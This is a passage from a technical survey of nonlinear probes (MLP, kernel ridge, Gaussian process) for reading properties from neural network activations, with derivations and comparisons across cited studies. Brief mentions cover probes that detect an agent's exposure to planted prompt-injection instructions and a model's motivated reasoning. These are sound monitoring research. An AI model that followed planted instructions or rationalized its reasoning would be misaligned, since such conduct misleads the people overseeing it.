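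The sample size also favoured the linear probe. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per layer and there were only 1,024 training examples, so logistic regression could already fit the training labels perfectly. MLP gains tend to grow with the training set, and this one may be too small for them to appear.

Trying ten configurations of each probe tuned logistic regression more thoroughly than the MLP. Logistic regression had only one hyperparameter to tune, the penalty, and ten values cover it well. The MLP ranges allow 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations, so a random sample of ten covers about 4% of them.

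Adding more candidate estimators can make the selected probe worse. When Kantamneni and colleagues added sparse-autoencoder probes to their candidates, the selection rule chose them on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUROC, so the tie-break determined the choice. The rule also assumes that validation data resemble test data. For experiments with wrong labels or shifted test data, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared logistic regression directly with one sparse-autoencoder probe.

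### Small gains and occasional large losses

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 that use linear probes include a check with an MLP probe. Most of these checks found small differences.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed four language models for the truth of medical statements written in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical notes. Replacing logistic regression with a 128-unit MLP raised AUROC by an average of 0.037 on facts absent from the training data. In an earlier version of the evaluation, the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. In the remaining combination, the MLP's AUROC was 0.059 higher.

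*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes for detecting hallucinations by three language models in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The MLP probe had the higher AUROC in 10 of 18 comparisons, but its largest gain was 0.030 and the median difference was below 0.002. Its largest loss was for Mistral with Hinglish prompts, where AUROC fell from 0.893 with the linear probe to 0.699 with the MLP. Since an MLP can represent any linear probe, that drop must come from the fitting.

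OpenVLA, a network that controls robots from images and instructions, gave a similar result. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes 48 times. The linear probe had the higher R² in 42 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level in 13 of them. The MLP never had a significant advantage.

Part of the linear probe's lead in such comparisons may come from the training settings. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed for signs that an AI agent had read text containing planted instructions. Averaged over four layers, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964, while an MLP with a shortcut connection around its hidden layer had 0.897. All the probes were trained for ten passes through the data with the same learning rate and batch size. These settings may suit a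 linear probe better than a larger network, so the result doesn't establish how well a tuned MLP would do.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests a linear probe and seven neural networks on predicting how often Qwen3-4B would solve a given problem, using the model's activations and the uncertainty of its word choices. The linear probe had a higher correlation than any of the networks, although the best network had a slightly lower average error. The network with a single hidden layer had the highest error, at 0.154.

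The networks' correlations followed no clear pattern with depth. With 512 units per layer, they were 0.778, 0.780, 0.765, 0.763 and 0.814 for one, three, five, seven and nine hidden layers. Variation between seeds could produce this, and the paper gives only one score for each network. The paper kept the linear probe, partly because the probe has to be refitted at every step of the language model's training.

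An MLP probe can also raise every score without changing how models or layers compare. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave language models text descriptions of a series of turns inside a room and probed for the direction the viewer ended up facing. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones on both models they examined most closely. With either probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, scored above the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell. The choice of probe would still matter for a claim about how much information a layer holds.

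### Cases where an MLP wins

Nonlinear probes improve on linear ones more consistently when the linear probe has clearly fallen short and there are many examples. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated time series from known formulas and probed nine forecasting networks for the parameters, such as the frequency of an oscillation. Their score divides the probe's correlation with the true parameter by that of an informed statistical estimate, so a score of 1 means the probe matches the estimate.

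Linear probes were already close to 1 for most parameters. The team therefore tried MLP probes with 64 or 256 hidden units on the difficult ones, with 131,070 training sequences and a validation set to choose dropout and weight decay:

| Parameter | Networks | Median linear score | Median MLP score | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation frequency | 9 | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
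| Dependence on the previous season | 9 | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| Slope of a trend | 1 (TimesFM 3) | 0.372 | 0.363 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The median gain is the median of the nine individual gains, so it differs from the gap between the two median scores. The sampling error of the linear scores in a closely related set of tests was at most 0.0034, so gains of this size are very unlikely to be test-set noise, but they are modest. For oscillation frequency, the MLP closed only a small part of the gap to the reference, and it did not recover the trend slope from TimesFM 3 at all. Yet TimesFM 3 responded almost perfectly to changes in slope. It handles trends in a separate pathway, so the probes were probably applied to the wrong part of the model.

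Gains as large as the one for disc colour in Othello-GPT are rare in language models, and an apparent gain of that size can come from a weak linear baseline. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. It tested whether the task's answer could be decoded from the activations in 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output layer decoded the answer in 61 of them, and a version of that layer with adjusted scale and offset for each activation decoded it in one more. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units decoded it in another five, and no method decoded it in the remaining five.

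The paper attributes the MLP's five successes to nonlinear encoding, but neither simpler decoder was a linear probe trained freely on the labels. Both were tied to the directions that the output layer uses, and the information might lie along other directions that an ordinary linear probe could find. To guard against another error, the paper trained the same MLP on arbitrary labels and counted the six cases where it did well on those too as failures.

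*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that MLP probes had an advantage in predicting which steps of a model's reasoning are important. In most combinations of model and dataset, the most accurate probe was an MLP with 128 hidden units that received each layer's activations separately. Some other probes used activations averaged over all layers.

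The number of hidden units had little effect. On HARP, a set of mathematics problems, probes of this type were 78.5 to 82.4% accurate with 16 units and 80.0 to 82.6% accurate with 4,096. These figures are somewhat too high because the paper reports the best evaluation accuracy at any point in training, which favours probes whose accuracy fluctuates most from one pass to the next.

An MLP probe sometimes outperforms a linear probe because it calculates the property itself. PatchTST, a forecasting network, first converts each stretch of 16 values into a vector with a linear map that loses no information. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed it for three properties that are nonlinear functions of the input, including volatility. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units performed best at this first layer, before the network had done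 any nonlinear processing. Linear probes improved only after a later block had transformed the activations. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP probe recovered more information about spatial relations than a linear probe did from the early layers of CLIP, an image-and-text model, but only about as much as the same MLP recovered from a list of the words in each caption.

The largest gain from a small neural probe came from an attention probe rather than an MLP. An attention probe receives the activations of every token and learns which tokens to weight most heavily. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained such probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The best attention probe was 88.0% accurate, compared with 31.9% for the best linear probe. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, which the paper takes as evidence that the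 probe reads the answer from the activations rather than computing it. This is weak evidence, because even a powerful probe can't learn anything from random labels that would generalize to new questions.

The attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues used has only two learned vectors of length d, one to weight each token and one to score it linearly. They compared it with logistic regression on the last token alone. Of the 11 listed datasets where logistic regression scored below 0.90, the attention probe did better on nine. Its largest gain was on recognising whether a place is in Manhattan, where AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.872. On the other 35 datasets, it did better on nine, tied on seven and did worse on 19. In the difficult cases, logistic regression may have lacked information from earlier tokens, and an MLP on the last token's activations would have lacked it too.

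## Kernel probes

For a given kernel and penalty, a kernel probe has an exact solution, so its score, unlike an MLP probe's, does not vary with the random seed. The formula for this solution generalises linear ridge regression.

### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression has the weights w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where each row of H is one training example. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(HᵀH + λI)Hᵀ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)

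so the weights also equal Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The prediction for a new vector h is then

w·h = (Hh)ᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

In this version the activations appear only in dot products. HHᵀ holds the dot products between pairs of training examples, and Hh holds those between the new vector and each training example. Kernel ridge regression replaces every dot product with a kernel k(h, h'):

f(h) = k(h)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

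K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training examples, and k(h) is the list of n similarities between h and those examples. As before, y has its mean subtracted, and the probe adds the mean back at the end. Before that step, the prediction is the weighted sum of similarities α₁k(h, h₁) + … + αₙk(h, hₙ), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

The replacement works because every valid kernel is a dot product between longer lists of features computed from h and h'. Kernel ridge regression is therefore a linear probe on those features, which never have to be computed explicitly. *Bandwidth Selection for Gaussian Kernel Ridge Regression via Jacobian Control* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2022) gives the equivalent problem of finding, among the functions the kernel can build, the one that minimises the squared errors plus λ times its squared norm, a measure of complexity that the kernel defines. Kernel ridge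 regression also gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian process with that kernel and noise variance λ.

A support vector machine uses the same kernels and weighted sum but a different loss. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y·f(h)), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Ridge regression would still penalize a score of 3 on a "yes" example for being 2 above the label. Examples beyond the margin get αᵢ = 0, so the prediction depends only on the others, called support vectors. The weights have no closed-form solution, but finding them is a convex problem, as in logistic regression. The scores are not probabilities, but AUROC doesn't require them to be.

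### Linear, polynomial and RBF kernels

| Kernel | Formula | Features it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | h·h' | The activations themselves |
| Polynomial | (h·h' + c)ᵖ | Products of up to p activations |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖h − h'‖²) | Infinitely many, with products of every order |

With a linear kernel, the probe is an ordinary linear probe. A polynomial kernel with p = 2 adds the square of each activation and the product of each pair. For d = 3,584, that makes about 6.4 million extra features, but each kernel evaluation accounts for all of them with one dot product of length 3,584.

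The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Many papers use a bandwidth σ instead, where γ = 1/(2σ²), so a large γ means a narrow bandwidth. With λ = 0, an RBF probe can reproduce any labelling of distinct training points.

### The XOR points with an RBF kernel

The probe can be solved by hand for the four points where two activations each take the value +1 or −1. These points form a square, with a squared distance of 4 between neighbouring corners and 8 between opposite corners. Let s = exp(−4γ), so neighbours have similarity s and opposite corners have similarity s². With the points in the order (+1, +1), (−1, −1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1), the first row of the kernel matrix K is 1, s², s, s.

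The XOR label ab is (+1, +1, −1, −1) in this order. Multiplying it by the first row of K gives 1 + s² − 2s = (1 − s)², and each other row gives the same number times that row's label. The XOR label is therefore an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue (1 − s)² = (1 − exp(−4γ))². The label a, which a linear probe can read, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − s² = 1 − exp(−8γ).

If y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the probe's predictions on the training points are y × μ/(μ + λ). This is the shrinkage S/(S + λ) from the earlier example of ridge regression with two activations. With λ = 0.1:

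| γ | Share of label a recovered | Share of XOR label recovered | Prediction for XOR at (1.3, 1.4), true value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 88% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 0.07 |

At γ = 0.01 the kernel is so wide that all four points are nearly identical, with similarities between 0.92 and 1. For small γ the eigenvalue of a is about 8γ and that of XOR about 16γ², so widening the kernel shrinks the nonlinear signal much faster than the linear one. At γ = 10 the probe fits all four training points well by memorising them, and a new point half a unit from the corner (+1, +1) has little similarity to it.

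The wide kernel's predictions are tiny but have the right signs, so the AUROC on these four points is still 1, though a little noise would lower it. Suppose the training labels contain, by chance, a component of 0.1 along activation a. The probe shrinks that component to 0.043 and the XOR signal to 0.015, so a dominates the ranking and the AUROC for XOR falls to 0.75. At γ = 0.5, the AUROC stays at 1 with the same noise. A researcher who tried only γ = 0.01 could conclude that the activations barely encode the property.

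The wide kernel also recovers 99% of the XOR label if the penalty is reduced to λ = 0.00001, so γ and λ have to be tuned together. More data helps too, because repeating the points multiplies every eigenvalue. With 65 copies of each point, the probe at γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 recovers half of the label.

The other two kernels need no bandwidth here. The linear kernel gives XOR an eigenvalue of 0, which is the earlier impossibility result in another form. The polynomial kernel (h·h' + 1)² gives it an eigenvalue of 8, enough to recover 99%.

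### Choosing the bandwidth

Allerbo and Jörnsten describe the same two failures in general. When the bandwidth is too narrow, the probe treats most new data as far from every training example and predicts zero, its default value. When the bandwidth is too wide, the probe treats every new point as about equally far from all the training examples, and if the fit is penalized, the fitted function is too simple.

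The right value of γ depends on the scale of the activations. If h has 4,096 independent activations with variance 1, the squared distance between two examples is about 8,192. With γ = 1 their similarity is exp(−8192), which a computer rounds to zero, so K is the identity matrix and the probe learns nothing that applies to new inputs. A γ near 1/8192 gives a typical similarity of 0.37.

The median heuristic automates this calculation. One version sets γ = 1/m², where m is the median distance between training examples. According to *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017), the kernlab package for R uses the median by default for support vector machines. The paper also describes a more careful practice of multiplying and dividing the median by powers of two, then choosing among the results by cross-validation.

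*HIDE and Seek* (2025) suggests a workable range of γ for language models. Its method detects hallucinations by using a kernel to measure statistical dependence between activations, so it is not a probe, but it also requires choosing γ. On Llama-3-8B, its AUC was stable for γ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ and fell rapidly from 0.1 upwards, so a default of γ = 1 on raw activations would have been far too large.

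### Cost and random features

The time to solve for α grows as n³, and the memory to store K grows as n². With 10,000 examples, K has 100 million entries and takes up 0.8 gigabytes. With 100,000 examples, K takes up 80 gigabytes, and solving for α takes about 1,000 times as much arithmetic. Each new value of γ requires a new K.

Mercier and Santin (2026), in *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, avoid the large matrix by solving a separate small problem for each prediction, using only the 100 nearest training examples. They tested this on image classification with activations from ResNet-18, a frozen vision network. The local kernel probe performed strongly at various training-set sizes, while an MLP with 512 hidden units did moderately better than a linear probe. They did not study how the results depend on the number of neighbours or the kernel.

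Random features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, approximate the kernel instead. For an RBF kernel, the researcher draws D random vectors ω with independent normal entries of variance 2γ, and D random shifts b between 0 and 2π. Each pair gives one feature:

z(h) = √(2/D) cos(ω·h + b)

The dot product of two examples' features equals exp(−γ‖h − h'‖²) on average, with a typical error proportional to 1/√D. A ridge regression on the D features therefore approximates the kernel probe. The computation needed to fit it grows with nD², which for 100,000 examples and 2,000 features is 2,500 times smaller than n³.

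A random-feature probe is also a neural network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights never train. Comparing it with an ordinary MLP probe gives an idea of how much learning those weights is worth. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, made such a comparison on a network that compresses video of a swinging pendulum into a few numbers. The network trained without labels. The probes then predicted the pendulum's angle from those numbers, by way of its cosine and sine. One probe had 512 random features using Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the other was an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units. The team trained the network ten times at each size:

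| Size of representation | Probe | Trained parameters | Angle error, best run | Angle error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random features | 1,026 | 1.62° | 15.8° |
| 2 | MLP | 17,154 | 0.28° | 13.5° |
| 8 | Random features | 1,026 | 0.17° | 0.20° |
| 8 | MLP | 17,922 | 0.20° | 0.23° |

The MLP's error on the two-dimensional representation was about a sixth of the random-feature probe's in the best run. The averages are less informative because some training runs of the network went badly and the errors varied by about 15° between runs. Quadrupling the number of random features reduced the best error only to 1.31°. Martini and colleagues attribute the gap to the curved relation between the two learned coordinates and the angle. The scale of the random weights may also have contributed, because it acts as a bandwidth and they set it with a standard formula instead of tuning it. Replacing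 the Softplus features with ReLU features, which have their own standard scale, raised the best error to 5.96°.

With eight dimensions, the two probes performed about equally well, although the data still lay close to a two-dimensional surface. The extra coordinates apparently made the angle easier to read with fixed features. The paper calls its random-feature probe "linear" because only its last layer is trained, but the probe as a whole is nonlinear. The comparison does not include a plain linear probe, so it does not measure how much of the angle the network encodes linearly.

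### Syntax in multilingual BERT

The best-known use of kernels in probing, from 2021, builds on the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The structural probe tests for grammatical structure in a language model's activations. A sentence's grammar can be drawn as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The probe learns a matrix B so that the distance ‖Bh − Bh'‖ between two words' transformed activations approximates the number of steps between the words in the tree. An algorithm then builds a tree by linking words that are close together.

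White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced that distance with one derived from a kernel:

distance² = k(h, h) − 2k(h, h') + k(h', h')

They applied the kernel to Bh and Bh', so each version of the probe trained the same matrix B and had the same number of parameters. For an RBF kernel the squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−‖Bh − Bh'‖²/2σ²). They also tried a polynomial kernel and a sigmoid kernel, which applies an S-shaped function to the dot product. The activations came from multilingual BERT, a language model from before the current generation of chatbots, on up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages. The attachment score is the percentage of links in the correct tree that the probe recovers:

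| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
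| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe had the highest attachment score in all six languages, and its gains over the linear probe were statistically significant. The polynomial kernel helped only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. On rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted distances with the true order for all pairs of words, the RBF probe did better than the linear probe in three languages and worse in the other three.

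White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, and they suggested that an RBF kernel fits because it resembles BERT's attention. BERT computes how much one word draws on another using the exponential of a dot product between transformed activations. If the transformed vectors u and v have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so an RBF kernel is also proportional to the exponential of a dot product. The resemblance is loose, because attention transforms the two words with different matrices while the probe uses one matrix for both. The probed activations also came from the last layer, which feeds no later attention layer. White and colleagues answered this second point by arguing that each layer only adds to the activations of the previous one, so the last layer should resemble those before it.

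They presented the equal parameter counts as a way to add nonlinearity without adding complexity, "at least if one treats the number of parameters as a good proxy". Parameter count is often a poor proxy for complexity. For example, an RBF kernel can fit any labels on the four XOR points, but a linear kernel with the same number of parameters cannot fit the XOR labels.

In the structural probe, however, the RBF kernel does not let the probe produce any trees that the linear probe cannot. The RBF distance always increases with ‖Bh − Bh'‖, and the tree-building algorithm depends only on the order of the distances, so for any given B the two probes produce the same tree and the same rank correlation. The RBF probe's gain therefore came from learning a better B during training.

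The probable cause is that the RBF distance levels off. Its square never exceeds 2, whereas two words can be many steps apart in the tree. Training can therefore do little to reduce the loss on distant pairs and mostly fits neighbouring words, which are the ones the attachment score counts. White and colleagues gave this explanation for the mixed rank correlations. The experiment is good evidence that the original training loss was not the best for recovering trees, but weak evidence that BERT encodes syntax nonlinearly.

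Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the 2021 probe and designed their own, which applies an RBF-like function to each word separately instead of comparing pairs. On the last layer of BERT, in English only, it scored 69.71 against 66.65 for a linear probe. On a larger version of BERT the difference was only 0.67 points.

### Three probes on audio activations

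Martel and colleagues compared the three families of probe on CLAP, a network that matches sounds with text descriptions, with d = 512. Their MLP had 64 hidden units and about 32,900 parameters. Their kernel probe was a ridge regression with an RBF kernel, γ = 1 and λ = 0.001, and it used at most 10,000 randomly chosen training examples to limit the cost. The table gives R² for the linear, MLP and kernel probes, in that order:

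| Dataset | Reverberation time | Loudness | Brightness in semitones |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.95 / 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Single notes | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Speech | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Songs, raw mixes | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.36 / 0.64 / 0.70 |
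| Songs, mastered | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.88 |

The MLP beat the linear probe in all 15 comparisons, and the kernel probe beat the linear probe in 14, losing only on reverberation in raw song mixes. The kernel probe had a higher R² than the MLP in five comparisons, a lower R² in six, and tied with it in four. Martel and colleagues intended the kernel probe as an approximate upper limit for nonlinear probes, but these results rule that out. On the largest dataset, the kernel probe nearly matched the MLP while training on 10,000 of the roughly 420,000 examples.

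A γ of 1 was less arbitrary than it would be on raw activations because Martel and colleagues first rescaled every vector to length 1, which limits squared distances to the range from 0 to 4. Two vectors at right angles then have a similarity of 0.14. But activations for recordings from one dataset may point in similar directions. If the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0.9, their similarity is 0.82, and the kernel behaves like the wide γ = 0.01 kernel on the XOR points. The small penalty reduces the damage because it shrinks weak signals less.

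They tried only one value of γ, so their results don't show how much a tuned kernel would have gained. On single notes, the kernel trailed the MLP by 0.05 on brightness, which could be due to γ, the penalty or the 10,000-example limit. They tested raising the limit to 100,000 only on the mastered songs, where it made no difference.

The clearest sign of poor tuning is the kernel probe's negative R² for loudness on audio networks that discard this information. R² was −0.29 for MERT and −0.31 for WavLM-Large, and it was also negative for Wav2Vec2. Tuning on validation data would have selected a larger penalty, which would have shrunk the predictions to the mean label and raised R² to about 0.

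### Adding a linear term

A kernel probe can lose to a linear probe even when the property is linear in the activations. A narrow RBF kernel has to build a straight slope out of many local bumps, and the penalty shrinks the slope along with everything else. Bing and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Kernel Ridge Regression with Linear Structure*, propose adding a linear term that has its own weights:

f(h) = w·h + g(h)

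Here g is a kernel function, and the penalty λ applies only to g. The method fits both parts together, and the solution still has a closed form.

They simulated 400 examples with three inputs and a target that mixed a linear trend with sine and cosine terms. In the notation used here, their kernels had γ = 0.01, 1 and 2. When the target was purely linear, the widest kernel predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression, and the narrow ones did much worse. As the nonlinear part grew, the narrow kernels overtook the widest one. Adding the linear term reduced the error at every bandwidth and made tuning less important. Without the term, a bandwidth set from the median distance did clearly worse than one chosen by cross-validation, but with it the two did nearly equally well.

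In a second simulation, with one input and a different kernel, the error of ordinary linear regression fell almost in proportion to 1/n when the target was linear, where n is the sample size. The error of kernel ridge regression fell more slowly, roughly as n^−0.6 to n^−0.7. The combined method's error fell as fast as linear regression's or slightly faster.

An unpenalised linear term is unsuitable for most probes on language models, where d often exceeds n. It could fit the training labels exactly and leave nothing for g to explain. For such cases Bing and Wang add a separate ridge penalty ν on w. The result is equivalent to kernel ridge regression, with a penalty of 1, on the combined kernel

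(1/ν) h·h' + (1/λ) k(h, h')

provided that the loss is the sum of squared errors. A very large λ turns this into a linear ridge probe and a very large ν turns it into an ordinary kernel probe, so validation data can choose anything in between. Their theory shows that, with a suitable ν, the bound on the error is no worse than for the kernel alone. The two simulations had only one and three inputs, so they say little about how large the benefit is with thousands of activations.

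### Learning the distance

The linear term does not solve the other weakness of a fixed kernel, which is that irrelevant activations count as much towards the distance as relevant ones. The Recursive Feature Machine learns the distance from the labels. It uses the kernel

k(h, h') = exp(−√((h − h')ᵀM(h − h')) / L)

where L is a bandwidth and M is a d × d matrix that weights the directions. M starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. The method fits a kernel probe and calculates the gradient of its predictions at each training example, meaning the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The new M is the average of the products ∇f∇fᵀ, so directions that strongly affect the prediction count for more in the next round. The procedure then repeats. If the first fit misses a signal entirely, its gradients contain no information about where to look for it.

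Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested this probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) later used it as a nonlinear probe for motivated reasoning in language models. The accuracies below are for each method's best single layer:

| Benchmark | Recursive Feature Machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
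|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The learned kernel scored below both linear probes on the first benchmark. On the last two it beat linear regression by less than 2 points, and each score had error bars of 3 to 6 points. Its only clear win was on the general HaluEval task, where Beaglehole and colleagues reused directions learned from question answering. But the two linear probes differed by 7.6 points on that task, more than twice the kernel's lead over the better one.

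## Gaussian process probes

Kernel ridge regression returns one score per input, with no indication of how much the training examples support it. A Gaussian process (GP) with the same kernel returns the same score and a measure of its uncertainty. It also provides a way to set the kernel without a validation set.

### A distribution over functions

A GP is a probability distribution over functions f that assign a number to every activation vector h. By definition, the values of f at any finite list of activation vectors have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually constant, and a kernel k(h, h') determine this distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between f(h) and f(h'), so f tends to have similar values at activation vectors that are similar under the kernel.

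The kernel determines which functions are likely before the probe is fitted to any labels. An RBF kernel produces smooth functions that can rise and fall many times. The Matérn kernel, a common alternative, also depends on distance but produces rougher functions. A linear kernel produces only linear functions. If the weights w of a linear probe are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance between its outputs w·h and w·h' is h·h', the linear kernel.

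The model treats each label as f(h) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Conditioning on n training labels, centred on zero, gives a new GP called the posterior. Its mean and variance at a new h are

mean(h) = k(h)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(h) = k(h, h) − k(h)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(h)

The GP posterior mean is the kernel ridge prediction with penalty λ = σ². A GP probe therefore detects the same signals as the matching kernel ridge probe, and any nonlinear gain comes from the kernel.

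The variance starts at k(h, h) and falls as training examples provide information about f(h). Take the four XOR points again, with an RBF kernel, γ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1:

| Activations | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a training point | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| (3, 3), far from all four points | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A kernel ridge probe gives the last two inputs nearly the same score, but the GP's variance distinguishes them. The centre lies among four labelled points whose labels cancel out, while (3, 3) is so far from all four that its variance is still at the prior value of 1.

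The variance formula does not include the labels y, so for fixed settings the variance depends only on where the training examples lie. Unusually noisy labels in one region do not raise the variance there. The total uncertainty about a new label is the posterior variance plus σ². More examples near h shrink the posterior variance but not σ².

### Setting the kernel by marginal likelihood

A researcher can choose γ and σ² by asking how probable the observed labels were under the GP before it was fitted to them. This quantity is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

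log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher for kernels that make labels like the observed ones likely. The second contains the determinant of K + σ²I, which is the product of its eigenvalues. A flexible kernel spreads its probability over many possible labellings and has a large determinant, so this term is higher for kernels that allow fewer patterns. The last term depends only on n.

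To see the trade-off, give each corner of the XOR square a companion with the same label, half a unit further from the centre. With σ² = 0.1 and eight points in total, the constant is −7.35 and the other terms are:

| γ | Fit term | Determinant term | Total with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −37.73 | +5.86 | −39.2 |
| 0.5 | −2.41 | +1.74 | −8.0 |
| 10 | −3.38 | −0.37 | −11.1 |

The widest kernel has the largest determinant term because its prior is concentrated on nearly flat functions, but the XOR labels are very improbable under it. At γ = 10, each corner has a similarity of only 0.08 to its companion, so their matching labels raise the marginal likelihood only slightly. The marginal likelihood is highest at γ = 0.5, which also gave the best prediction for a new point in the earlier example.

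On the original four points alone, the totals are −21.2, −6.2 and −5.7, so the formula selects γ = 10, the kernel that only memorises. No two nearby points among these four share a label, so they provide no evidence for a smoother function. Marginal likelihood uses every labelled example for fitting, which helps when labels are scarce, but it can still select a poor kernel with very few labels.

Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, had a related problem when they fitted GPs to frozen CLIP embeddings, using at most 16 labelled images per class. They trained a separate GP for each class, using only images of that class, all labelled 1. A kernel wide enough to treat those images as identical fits the constant labels perfectly and has a tiny determinant, both of which raise the log marginal likelihood. They therefore excluded any bandwidth whose log marginal likelihood exceeded a cap.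 In a version that also used learned text prompts, a cap of −5 raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.929 to 0.936, while a tighter cap of −10 gave 0.931.

### Yes-or-no labels

The posterior formulas assume Gaussian noise, which "yes" or "no" labels cannot have. The natural model for these labels passes f(h) through the logistic function to get the probability of "yes". The posterior is then proportional to the Gaussian prior times one logistic factor per example, so it is not Gaussian, and the integrals needed for predictions have no exact formula.

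One remedy is to treat the labels as the numbers 0 and 1 and use GP regression. This often ranks inputs well, but its predictions are not probabilities and can fall outside 0 to 1. Other methods approximate the true posterior with a Gaussian. Wang and colleagues adapted a 2018 method that converts each label into numerical observations with known noise, so the exact GP regression formulas apply.

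Gaussian process probes start from a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability g(h) that an input's label is "yes". Both of its parameters equal ε. When ε is below 1, the distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, which suits a concept with clear-cut labels. When ε = 1, all probabilities are equally likely, and when ε is larger, they cluster around 0.5.

A Beta variable can be written as t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent Gamma variables, which are always positive. Wang and colleagues approximate the logarithm of each by a Gaussian with variance v = log(1 + 1/ε) and mean log ε − v/2. They model the two logarithms, f₁ and f₂, as separate GPs, and the probability of "yes" becomes

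g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₁(h) − f₂(h))))

A "yes" label changes the Beta parameters from (ε, ε) to (ε + s, ε), where the strength s is the weight of one observation. A "no" label changes them to (ε, ε + s). The method then converts the new parameters into one numerical observation for f₁ and one for f₂.

This example update uses the paper's settings, ε = 0.1 and s = 5. Before any labels, v = log 11 = 2.40, and both latent functions have mean log 0.1 − 1.20 = −3.50. A "yes" label gives f₁ an observation of log 5.1 − 0.09 = 1.54, with noise variance log(1 + 1/5.1) = 0.18. At the labelled input, the mean of f₁ moves 2.40/(2.40 + 0.18) = 0.93 of the way from −3.50 to 1.54, reaching 1.19. The observation for f₂ equals its prior mean of −3.50, so its mean stays the same, but its variance halves.

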